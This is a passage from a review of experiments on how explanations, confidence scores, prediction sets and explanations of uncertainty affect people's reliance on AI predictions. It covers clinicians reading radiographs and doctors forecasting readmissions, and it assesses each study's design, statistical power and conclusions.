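A fair test would randomly assign doctors to five groups and give them a model with thousands of inputs and the cases of real patients whose outcomes are known. All the doctors would see the patient's file and the model's prediction. One group would see nothing else. The other four would each see one additional item: the list of weights, the overall error record, a local explanation, or the model's reliability on that patient. Half of the reliability group should see only the reliability figure, and the other half should see the figure and the reason for it, because the proposal calls for both.

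The reliability information must come from other patients than those in the test, so that it contains realistic mistakes, including false alarms.

Everyone should also know how often the model is right overall and how often they are right themselves, because a doctor can't use "65%" without something to compare it with. Giving the overall figure only to the reliability groups would make the comparison unfair to the others. The simplest solution is to tell all five groups, although the overall error record must then include more detail, such as error rates for each kind of prediction, to differ from the control.

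Doctors need a reason to try, and a fixed payment for each correct forecast would give them one, provided that the researchers also judge them by correct forecasts. Hullman and colleagues point out that an experiment that pays people by one rule and evaluates them by another can mistake sensible behaviour for bias. If missing a readmission is worse than predicting one that doesn't happen, both the payment and the evaluation should reflect that.

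The test also has to leave room for improvement. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that the model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by combining their judgments. The readmission example has a milder form of this problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 85% to 87%, researchers would need about 4,700 decisions per group, or nearly 120 doctors judging 40 patients each. If half the patients in the test were of the rare type, accuracy would be 77.5% for always following the model and 82.5% for knowing the type, so about 1,000 decisions per group would be enough.

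These numbers hold only if doctors use the information perfectly and each decision is independent of the others. If doctors achieved only half of the possible gain, the second design would need about 4,200 decisions per group. The researchers would also have to tell the doctors about the unusual mix of patients and then recalculate the results for the usual mix.

The main outcome should be the share of correct decisions. Tests should also report separately the losses from doctors relying on the model too much or too little overall, and the losses from their failure to tell when to rely on it. Ratings of trust and helpfulness can show whether doctors would want to use a display, but not whether it improves their decisions.

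With this design, researchers could tell which part of the proposal is right. If case-specific reliability beats the weight list but not the overall error record, the benefit comes from learning about correctness, whether for one case or all of them hardly matters. If local explanations do as well as reliability information, doctors can infer correctness from reasons after all. To find out whether the number of inputs matters, researchers would have to repeat the test with a model of perhaps ten inputs. If the weight list did just as badly with that model, its length would not be the problem.

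## Experiments comparing local with global explanations

No experiment with doctors seems to have compared a list of a model's thousands of weights with information about how reliable the model is in a specific case. In the closest experiments, some people received local explanations and others received global ones. Most of these explanations gave reasons for the model's outputs, so the comparisons can show whether it matters if an explanation covers one case or the whole model, but not whether people make better decisions when they learn how reliable the model is.

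Five comparisons measured how people performed. In one, 220 physicians in the United States diagnosed chest radiographs in 2022 with advice from a simulated AI. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) re-analysed two of their own experiments, in which people recruited online judged loan and job applications. In *Are you sure?*, by Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020), online participants predicted students' grades. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, by Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), computer scientists used a system that recommends research papers.

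| Task | People | Model inputs | "Local" explanation | "Global" explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 220 physicians | An image | Boxes around the areas behind the diagnosis | A typical example of the diagnosis, next to the patient's image |
| Loan applications | 146 | 12 | SHAP values | An anchor |
| Job applications | 96 | 10 | Contribution of each input | Rules or descriptions for the whole model |
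| Students' grades | 80 | 14 | LIME | LIME explanations of three representative students |
| Research papers | 30, then another 30 | 15,000 terms | The two to four terms that counted most for this paper | The 80 terms most related to the user's interests |

### Different meanings of "global"

The entries in the right-hand column vary widely. An anchor explains a single prediction, so everyone who judged loans saw some kind of local explanation. The typical radiograph also explains a single diagnosis, because the physician read beside it that the AI had found this patient's image similar to the example. The three representative students are a small set of local explanations, chosen with the selection method from the LIME paper. Only the experiments with job applications and research papers provided something close to a description of the whole model.

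Experiments define local and global explanations differently. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, which concerns a simulated diagnostic system, a global explanation describes the diagnostic process and a local one justifies a particular diagnosis. A result about "global explanations" from one experiment may therefore not hold for another.

Most of the models were also small. Those in the experiments on loans, jobs and grades had 10 to 14 inputs, which anyone can read through in a minute, so these experiments can't test premise 1, that people cannot use global descriptions of high-dimensional models. Radiographs have many pixels, but there was no large model to describe because radiologists had written the simulated AI's advice and drawn its explanations by hand. Only the recommender system had as many inputs as the models the proposal is meant for.

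### Following correct advice

The 220 physicians were 132 radiologists and 88 specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight patients. They looked at the radiograph, saw the AI's advice with one type of explanation, and then accepted, changed or rejected the advice. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two.

| | Correct diagnoses with local explanations | Correct diagnoses with global explanations |
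|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| All cases | 75.7% | 70.7% |

The difference was significant when the AI was right (p < 0.001) but not when it was wrong (p = 0.39). Physicians also spent less time on advice that came with boxes, about 19 seconds instead of 23, and moved towards it faster whether or not it was correct. Accepting the AI's advice more readily helps as long as the advice is usually right. But the AI was right in about 75% of cases, so even the physicians with local explanations did no better overall than if they had accepted all its advice. Since every physician saw an explanation, the difference could mean that boxes help or that comparison images hinder.

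The screen also displayed the AI's confidence, a number between 65% and 94% that the experimenters had picked at random, so it was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. When the AI was right, the non-radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only if the displayed confidence was high, and the radiologists only if it was low. The reason is hard to determine because the experimenters also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical examples when the number was high.

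Cau and Spano found a similar advantage for local explanations. In 1,066 decisions where the model was right, a local explanation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.46 (p = 0.03), and high model confidence multiplied them by 2.83. When confidence was low, their fitted model predicts 59% accuracy with local explanations and 49% with global ones. When confidence was high, it predicts 81% and 73%. They describe the gain as about 6%, which is smaller than these figures suggest. Because this analysis includes only cases where the model was right, a decision counts as correct whenever it agrees with the model. People who followed every recommendation would get a perfect score, so the result can't show that anyone became better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

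Burkart and colleagues asked participants for estimates instead of yes-or-no decisions. Each of the 80 participants predicted the final grades of five students, on a scale from 0 to 20, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. One group got advice from a linear regression, with a display of the inputs that raise or lower a grade. The other three groups got advice from a random forest: one with no explanation, one with a local explanation, and one with a global explanation. The last row of the table shows the weight of advice, where 1 means adopting the model's prediction.

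| | Regression with its inputs shown | Forest alone | Forest with local explanation | Forest with global explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average error | 4.64 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| People's average error before advice | 6.48 | 6.32 | 6.01 | 6.12 |
| People's average error after advice | 5.12 | 4.51 | 3.70 | 3.93 |
| Weight of advice | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The local and global explanations of the forest did almost equally well, with no significant difference between them. The weights were 0.56 for local and 0.55 for global explanations, which hardly supports Burkart and colleagues' conclusion that participants used local explanations more. The local explanation reduced the final error compared with the forest alone (p = 0.038, one-sided), while the evidence for the global one was weaker (p = 0.091). Both p-values may be too low. Differences of this size would not normally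 be significant with only 20 people per group, so the tests apparently counted each person's five answers as independent.

If the five students were typical, everyone who got advice from the forest would have done best to copy it, because its average error was smaller than the students'. Explanations could therefore improve people's estimates just by making them follow the model more closely. Weight of advice was highest for the regression, but final estimates were worst because it was the less accurate model. Since the two models differed in both readability and accuracy, this comparison doesn't show that readable models give worse advice.

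### Catching wrong advice

The doctor with the readmission model needs help mainly on the patients the model gets wrong. The advantage of local explanations largely disappears on such cases. When the AI was wrong, physicians in the radiograph experiment gave the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either type of explanation. They saw relatively few wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

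Cau and Spano examined 133 decisions in which the model was wrong and had low confidence. They divided people by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Local explanations reduced copying of the wrong advice from about 28% to 11% among low scorers, but increased it from 17% to about 24% among high scorers. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may engage more with the explanation and convince themselves that the model's wrong answer is right.

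This is weak evidence for designing different displays for different personalities. The opposite effects in the two groups are only just significant (p = 0.041), and the published figures are inconsistent. The fitted coefficients imply that people copied the wrong advice between 62% and 81% of the time, at least in the hiring task, far more often than the percentages in the text indicate. The effects have the same direction in both sets of figures. The analysis also leaves out the model's confident mistakes, which are probably the most dangerous ones.

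An interview study of radiologists suggests that different explanations may reveal different faults. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists worked with an AI that assessed how far a cancer had spread. One display let them check individual lesions and notice local errors, but it didn't let them judge the logic behind the AI's classification. They found a more abstract display hard to interpret, but it exposed errors in the overall decision process, which lowered their confidence in the system. These are themes from interviews, so they don't show how many errors each display would help a radiologist catch.

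### A recommender with 15,000 terms

Radensky and colleagues tested the model most like the kind the proposal is about. Their system scored computer science papers with a linear model over 15,000 words and word pairs. The global explanation showed the 80 terms most related to the user's interests and let the user search the rest. The local explanation multiplied each term's weight by a measure of its prominence in the paper, then showed two to four high-scoring terms, chosen with some randomness for variety. For example, if a user's feed is about misinformation, the explanation of one paper might be "fake news" and "twitter".

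In the first experiment, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their own. Half of them tried the local and the global explanations in turn, and the other half saw both together. Those who saw both together felt better able to explain how the system should change than the other half did with only the global explanation (p = 0.015) or only the local one (p = 0.030). Neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Nine of the 30 said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one said that about the global explanation. The screen layout may have contributed to this difference.

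The second experiment came closer to measuring discrimination. Another 30 researchers judged whether six recommended papers were relevant to a given topic, and only three of them were. They also guessed which of three new papers the system would rank last. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either task. On one of the two topics, people with both explanations took longer to judge relevance than people with only one, but a follow-up with time limits found no clear advantage for any version.

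These results neither confirm nor refute the proposal's prediction that the global description of such a model should be nearly useless. With 15 people in each group, two groups would have to differ by about one standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could also judge a paper's relevance from its title and abstract, so they hardly needed an explanation. The global explanation that users saw was a ranked list of 80 terms, because nobody expected them to read all 15,000 weights. This shortened list is a much stronger alternative to local explanations than the full list would be.

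### Judging whether a model is fair or trustworthy

Global explanations may work better when people are judging the model itself. Dodge and colleagues (*Explaining Models*, 2019) asked more than 160 people recruited online to judge the fairness of a model that uses a handful of facts about defendants to predict whether they will reoffend. They tested two global and two local types of explanation. One of the local types listed changes to a defendant's data that would have reversed the prediction, such as a different race. According to Radensky and colleagues' summary, local explanations were more helpful for judging fairness case by case, while people found global ones more useful for understanding the model.

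That fits the different needs of a defendant's lawyer, who needs to know whether race changed one prediction, and a regulator, who needs to know whether the model disadvantages a group. But an unfair prediction, one that would change with the defendant's race, may still turn out to be correct, so the experiment is little help to a judge who wants to know which predictions will come true.

Newen and colleagues asked 196 people to compare two models that read handwritten digits. Of these, 96 saw only accuracy figures, while the other 100 also saw a display that combined global and local information about uncertainty. It showed a map of the whole dataset with the uncertain cases marked, next to sample images for which the model's predictions were certain or uncertain. The display didn't make people more satisfied with the explanation (p = 0.25) or raise their trust (p = 0.93). Newen and colleagues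 report that it significantly increased mistrust, but the p-value is 0.07, above their own threshold of 0.05.

Participants in this study never saw the map and the images separately, so it can't show which of the two works better. When the researchers asked what they had relied on, 36 of the 85 who answered named the number of certain or uncertain points and 29 named the individual images. Participants only rated models and explanations, and never had to decide whether to follow a prediction.

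### Local explanations compared with none

Medical researchers have compared AI advice with and without local explanations more often than they have compared local with global explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, counts 13 studies that measured how explanations of various kinds affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

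The individual experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that 86 intensive care doctors changed the doses they prescribed in response to AI suggestions, but no more so when the AI also listed its most important inputs. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much the explanations had influenced them. Bansal et al. and Zhang et al. both found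 that explanations added no benefit beyond a confidence score on tasks where people and the AI were about equally good.

These experiments provide little evidence on whether a local explanation can expose a bad model, which was the main hope behind the wolf and husky demonstration. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two patients without AI and then six with an AI's predictions. About half of the clinicians also saw images explaining the predictions.

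Jabbour and colleagues deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions. The explanations showed that these models relied on irrelevant features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

With standard predictions and explanations, the clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI, a gain that includes the effect of the predictions themselves. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent the drop.

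Most of the students in the husky experiment noticed the snow, but they had studied machine learning, and the researchers asked them directly about the classifier. The clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, and the image was one more thing to look at. This difference weakens the argument that a local explanation would have saved the asthmatic patients in the pneumonia example.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

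*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) offers a general account of these disappointing results. It argues that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer, so showing how the model reasoned is not enough.

Suppose an AI picks exit B as the way out of a maze. If it draws its path from the entrance to B, anyone can check whether the path runs through a wall. A faithful list of the image features that led to this choice would not show whether B is the right exit, because the list could look just as sensible if B were a dead end.

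Fok and Weld support their account with earlier experiments, in many of which the explanations gave people no way to verify the answer. Radensky and colleagues mention an exception that also fits this account. In an experiment on question answering, explanations helped people judge the answers better than the AI's confidence did, perhaps because the explanations contained information people had not yet seen. In other experiments, the explanations mostly showed how the model had weighted facts people already had.

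Some results from the radiograph experiment support the same conclusion. When the AI correctly reported a broken rib, 64% of the physicians who saw a box gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. A box shows a physician where to look so she can see the fracture for herself, while an example from another patient doesn't help her find it.

The same experiment also raises a problem for the account. A box around a healthy part of the lung should let a physician verify that there is no pneumonia there, yet physicians with boxes still accepted most of the wrong advice. Either the images were too ambiguous to show whether the advice was right, or the physicians could have verified the advice but didn't.

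Fok and Weld's claim is also too strong if "explanation" includes reliability explanations. The red warning that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues displayed didn't let anyone verify an apartment's price, but it improved people's estimates by giving them a reason to doubt the model. The claim is more convincing for explanations of a model's reasons, which most of the experiments had tested.

Fok and Weld add that most decision tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Forecasting readmission is one of them, so if Fok and Weld are right, better lists of reasons will help the doctor little.

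### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, consider the other possibility, that people could check the AI's answer but choose not to. They argue that people weigh the effort and benefits of thinking about the task against those of simply accepting the answer, whereas many researchers had attributed over-reliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. On this view, explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking easy enough compared with doing the task unaided.

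A simplified version of this choice is that a person checks an answer if

q × d × V > C

where q is the probability that the model is wrong, d is the chance that checking reveals the mistake, V is the value of correcting it and C is the cost of checking. In these terms, Fok and Weld's complaint is that for most explanations d is close to zero. Vasconcelos and colleagues are mainly concerned with C and V.

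They tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In an easy maze, people can find the exit almost as quickly as they can check the AI's path, so an explanation that draws the path should make little difference. In a hard maze, the drawn path saves a lot of work. As expected, explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to read and on how much money people could earn for a right answer.

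This is stronger evidence than a survey of past failures, because the researchers changed the effort required and the rewards themselves, and behaviour changed with them. But a path through a maze lets people verify the answer completely, and few explanations of real models do. The experiments show that people will check when checking is possible and takes little effort, but not that making a list of SHAP values easier to read would help anyone find a wrong forecast.

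The account based on the effort of checking does explain some earlier results. The researchers who judged recommended papers could read a title as quickly as an explanation, so the explanations saved them no effort. The account also fits the meal experiments of Buçinca and colleagues, where preferences reversed once people could skip the explanations. It fits other results less well. Physicians got through the advice faster when it came with boxes, so checking had probably become easier, yet they caught no more mistakes. And if people who enjoy thinking find checking an answer less of an effort, local explanations should have helped them most in the experiments of Cau and Spano, but there the explanations seemed to do harm.

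The inequality shows how reliability information could help even when a forecast can't be verified, although neither account is specifically about such information. Local explanations are supposed to raise d or lower C, whereas a reliability estimate gives the doctor q, which differs between her patients.

Suppose she needs ten minutes to check a file carefully, and considers a corrected forecast worth 100 minutes of her time. Suppose also that checking reveals half of the model's mistakes and never leads her to reject a correct prediction. If she knows only that the model is wrong about 15% of all patients, a check is worth 0.15 × 0.5 × 100 = 7.5 minutes, less than the ten it takes, so she checks nobody. If she knows each patient's type, a check is worth 5 minutes for a common patient and 17.5 for a rare one, so she checks only the rare ones.

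A reliability explanation could also make each check more productive. If the errors come from missing information about home care, she can skip most of the file and ask about that.

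## Experiments with confidence, prediction sets and reliability explanations

Premise 4 is that people who receive case-specific information about reliability rely on the model more appropriately. Researchers have tested this with confidence scores, sets of possible answers and, more recently, written explanations of why a model is uncertain.

### Confidence scores

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. They gave their own answer, saw the model's output, and then chose between their answer and the model's. They gained five cents for each correct final answer and lost two for each wrong one.

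Half of the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model is correct on similar individuals. The researchers had checked that the scores matched the outcomes. Each participant judged 40 cases, eight from each of five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%. Because many of these cases were hard, the model was right only 75% of the time, compared with 65% for people on their own.

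Participants who saw the confidence scores adopted the model's answer more often when its confidence was high than when it was low, while the others followed it about equally often at every level (p < 0.001 for the difference in pattern). Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration. It occurred even among participants who had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing the model's prediction. However, the scores did not significantly change the accuracy of people's final answers.

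The researchers' explanation is that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. People were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, even the lowest, where a calibrated model is right only about 55% of the time. Someone who knew only the confidence score would therefore have done best to follow the model every time. Participants who relied on their own judgement when the score was low were slightly less accurate than the model.

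Even with more skilful participants, the experiment would probably have missed a benefit. Suppose people had been right 65% of the time in the lowest band. Overruling the model there would have raised accuracy by ten points on a fifth of the cases, or two points overall. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 77% requires more than 7,000 independent decisions per group, and this experiment had 1,440.

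### When people and models make the same mistakes

As in the readmission example, the overlap between the person's errors and the model's sets a ceiling on their joint accuracy, however good the information about reliability. With the accuracies in this experiment, 65% for people and 75% for the model, the ceiling could lie anywhere between 75% and 100%:

| Overlap between errors | Only the person right | Only the model right | Both wrong | Highest possible joint accuracy |
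|---|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 25% | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| Independent errors | 16.25% | 26.25% | 8.75% | 91.25% |
| As large as possible | 0% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

In the last row, the person is never right when the model is wrong, so a perfect reliability score would be useless to her.

The experiment built in some overlap between the participants' information and the model's. To give laypeople some expertise, the researchers showed them how many out of ten people with each attribute earn more than $50,000, using numbers calculated from the model's training data. Participants and the model therefore drew on the same eight attributes and the same records. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling them so. But this lowered the model's accuracy on test data only from 84% to 83%, so knowing marital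 status gave participants little advantage.

A low ceiling is one obstacle, and the other is that the score has to identify cases where the person is more accurate than the model. If the model is more accurate at every level of confidence, a score can improve joint accuracy only by leading people to follow the model more often, even if they would have avoided many of its errors.

A hospital can check both conditions before it displays a score. It needs a few hundred cases in which doctors made forecasts without seeing the model's, so that it can compare their accuracy with the model's at each level of confidence. The doctor in the readmission example passes this check because she is more accurate than the model on rare patients. That advantage presumably comes from something she learns at the bedside. With only the 2,000 inputs, she would probably find rare patients difficult too.

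### Confidence with and without reasons

In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, nine people saw SHAP values instead of a confidence score. They followed the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, just like people who saw only its prediction. The sample was very small, but the researchers offer a plausible explanation. Marital status often topped the list of reasons for predicting a high income, and it seems a sensible reason whether the model's confidence is high or low. Someone trained in machine learning could work out the confidence by adding up the positive and negative bars, but the participants may not have known this.

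Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations and confidence together on a much larger scale, with 1,626 participants. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that neither the person's judgment nor the AI's could be ignored. Some participants saw the AI's answer with its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or justified the answer to a logic question in a few sentences.

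People and AI together did better than either alone in every condition. The income experiment did not produce this complementary performance. But adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve performance further. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its answer either way.

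The matched accuracies explain why these effects cancelled out. When two partners are equally accurate, each is right in as many of their disagreements as the other, so following the AI more often across the board gains nothing. When the AI is far ahead, the same indiscriminate push raises people's accuracy and looks like a success for explanations. Bansal and colleagues found this situation throughout the earlier literature:

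| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews, another study | 54.6% correct | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Income | 65% correct | 75% | 73% |
| Fat content of meals | 46% correct | 75% | 74% |
| Apartment prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In each row, people did better with the AI than without it, and the AI would have done better still without them.

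The researchers also tried to use explanations to signal reliability. Their adaptive version explained only the predicted answer when the AI was confident, and also explained the runner-up when it was not. The idea came from a pilot study with beer reviews, in which highlighting words supporting each answer made people somewhat less inclined to accept wrong advice. In the main study, the adaptive version did not significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations, though there were hints that people's agreement with the AI shifted in the right direction.

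The experiment compared confidence alone with confidence plus reasons, so it doesn't show how much the confidence score itself contributed. People might also have outperformed the AI if they had seen only its answers. When reading reviews, they may have caught errors that a classifier makes because it weighs words instead of following the meaning.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested explanations without confidence information. They assigned 300 people to predict either incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with no AI help, an AI's prediction, or a prediction and an anchor explanation. On incomes, where the AI was right 84% of the time, both kinds of help raised accuracy compared with working alone, but adding the anchor made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). On reoffending, where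 the AI was right 69% of the time and people working alone 64%, neither kind of help made a significant difference.

Even without an explanation, people in this experiment followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. The anchors did not significantly improve this ability to tell them apart. Still, only 14 of the 200 people with AI advice were more accurate than the predictions they received, and some of those 14 may have been lucky, since each person judged only 50 cases. Ten of the 14 were judging defendants without explanations, where the AI had the smallest lead.

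### Adding one kind of information at a time

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, object that researchers treat confidence scores and explanations as competing methods, although people need explanations mainly to understand a model. They gave four groups, 112 people in all, progressively more information about an income model that was right 75% of the time. Everyone answered 16 questions, first alone and then with help.

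| Information shown | Correct before help | Correct after help | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 70.5% | 77.9% | 7.4 (2.5 to 11.8) |
| Prediction and confidence | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.5 (0.4 to 7.8) |
| The same, plus the model's record for each answer | 77.6% | 79.9% | 2.2 (−1.1 to 5.4) |
| The same, plus local and global SHAP explanations | 76.7% | 78.3% | 1.6 (−1.3 to 4.7) |

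Papantonis and Belle conclude that a confidence score is enough to improve performance, because every group that saw one ended up significantly above the model's 75% accuracy, while the group with bare predictions did not. The evidence for this is weak. The group with bare predictions finished only 0.6 points behind the group with scores, and the lower end of its interval was 74.7%, just below the model's accuracy. It also gained the most of the four groups, partly because it began with the lowest accuracy. The table therefore gives no good reason to prefer any of the four displays.

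The effect of help varied with how confident people and the model were. The researchers had chosen cases that laypeople found either easy or hard, and participants rated their own confidence. Where people tended to be unsure and the model was confident, accuracy rose by between 7 and 22 points, depending on the group. Where people were confident and the model was not, accuracy hardly changed. Where both were confident, it fell by about five points in the two groups given the most information, though only the drop in the group with explanations was significant.

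People seem to compare the model's reliability with their own only roughly, by keeping their own answers when they feel sure of them. This works as long as their confidence is a good indicator of their accuracy.

The explanations did improve understanding. When asked which input had most influenced the prediction for a particular person, 64% of the group with explanations answered correctly, and nobody in the other groups did. The group with explanations was also better at predicting the model's output. But it was no better than the group shown only predictions at judging whether two new predictions were correct. Two questions are a crude test, but the result agrees with the apartment experiments, in which people who could simulate a model were no better at correcting it.

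### Scores that are wrong or misdescribed

The third group in the table also saw a record of the model's performance, which listed it as correct 91% of the time when it predicted an income below $100,000 and 59% of the time when it predicted one above. People took this into account. When they were unsure and disagreed with a confident model, they switched to a "below" prediction 89% of the time and to an "above" prediction 41% of the time. In the group that saw only the confidence score, the figures were 60% and 57%. These percentages are rough because there were few such disagreements.

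However, Papantonis and Belle define the two figures as recall, the share of people in each income group whom the model classifies correctly, which differs from the share of its predictions that are correct. Half of the people in the test earned more than $100,000. Suppose the model recognised 59% of them and 91% of the others, which averages to its 75% accuracy. Then, for every 100 people in each group, its "above" predictions were right 59 times out of 68, or 87%, and its "below" predictions 91 times out of 132, or 69%. On this reading, the screen led people to distrust the more accurate predictions. A display that changes behaviour so strongly can do harm if it describes a correct number wrongly.

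*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people's final decisions were more accurate when the AI was presented as more confident than it really was. This can happen when people discount the scores they are shown. Suppose the doctor subtracts 20 points from every score. She reads the calibrated scores of 90% for common patients and 65% for rare ones as 70% and 45%. Both are below her own 75% accuracy, so she ignores the model and gets 7,500 forecasts right. If the scores are inflated to 99% and 80%, she reads them as 79% and 60%, follows the model for common patients only, and gets 8,700 right.

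A colleague who takes the scores at face value would still do better with calibrated ones. A hospital cannot inflate the scores by an amount that suits both doctors, and doctors who discover the inflation will probably discount the scores even more. Practice with feedback seems a safer way to help people who trust the model too little.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* also describes research in which people's trust in a model depended more on the model's stated and observed accuracy than on the confidence score for each prediction, which had little effect. This need not contradict the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which measured what people did rather than how much they trusted the model.

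### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers instead of a score. For a photograph of a black bird, the set might contain only "crow" when the model's confidence is high, and "crow, raven, jackdaw, blackbird" when it is low. The size of the set indicates how reliable the model is on that image, and its contents suggest alternatives.

In 2024, Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with a preregistered analysis, comparing conformal prediction sets with sets that had the same coverage but a fixed number of answers. People who saw the conformal sets were more accurate. Both groups saw alternative answers, so the benefit must come from letting the size of the set vary with the case.

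This is some of the clearest experimental evidence for premise 4, but it doesn't show how the sets helped. People may have read a long set as a warning and examined those cases more carefully, or short sets may have helped just by removing wrong options. Suppose conformal sets contain one label for easy images and six for hard ones, while fixed sets need three labels for every image to reach the same coverage. Someone who picks at random from the set will then do much better on easy images with the conformal sets, without thinking about reliability.

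Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and colleagues got less favourable results in an image-labelling experiment published the same year. They compared conformal sets with displays of the model's single best answer or a fixed number of top answers. On easy images, people shown conformal sets did no better than people shown the other displays, and sometimes did worse. On images unlike the model's training data, the sets helped somewhat, especially when they were small.

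The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different comparisons. A prediction set can only distract people on an easy image, where the model's top answer is usually right. It helps on a strange image because the top answer is often wrong, and people can look at the image and pick the right label from a short list that contains it. But the sets were therefore most useful on images for which conformal prediction no longer guarantees its coverage, and a person looking at a single image can't tell whether the right label is missing from the list.

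Prediction sets are less promising for the doctor than for someone labelling images. Readmission has only two possible outcomes, so she would learn as much from a confidence score with a marked threshold. Sets could help her more with a diagnosis, where there are many possible answers and she can order a test to decide between the few left in the set.

### What users believe about a language model's answers

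Chatbots usually give answers and reasons without a confidence score, so users have to guess how reliable each answer is. In experiments published in 2025, Steyvers and colleagues compared these guesses with the models' own confidence on multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They measured a calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's, and a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

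People overestimated how often the models' answers were correct when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. How thoroughly a model argues for an answer is therefore a poor sign of the answer's reliability. This is a further reason to doubt that people can infer correctness from written reasons, at least on questions where they can't check the answer.

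The researchers then reworded the explanations to express more doubt when the model's internal confidence was lower, and both gaps narrowed. People can therefore take in information about reliability from ordinary sentences, without seeing a percentage. The change improved people's beliefs about the answers, but whether it leads to better decisions depends on what else they can do when they doubt an answer, such as looking it up.

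The method also needs an internal confidence that helps separate the model's correct answers from its errors. For the small language models whose stated percentages did this hardly better than chance, more careful wording would only have passed on unreliable estimates. Rewording can bring people's ability to tell correct answers from errors closer to the model's, but it can't add information that the model's confidence lacks.

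### Explaining uncertainty to fact-checkers

The proposal is to give the reason behind a reliability estimate as well as the estimate itself. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such reasons with 208 people recruited online. A language model with 14 billion parameters labelled eight claims from fact-checking websites as true or false and gave a certainty for each verdict. For each claim, participants could also open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

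One group saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, which the researchers produced with the method of Sun and colleagues and then lightly edited. Another group saw explanations of the verdict. The remaining participants saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the certainty.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
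| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Appropriate choices overall | 70% | 68% | 69% |

(An appropriate choice is using a correct verdict or doing more research on a wrong one. Half of the verdicts were wrong.)

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts (p = 0.16) or to how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones (p = 0.91). The experiment was sized to detect medium effects, so the seven-point gap in the use of wrong verdicts between people who read about the uncertainty and people who read about the verdict could be real or due to chance.

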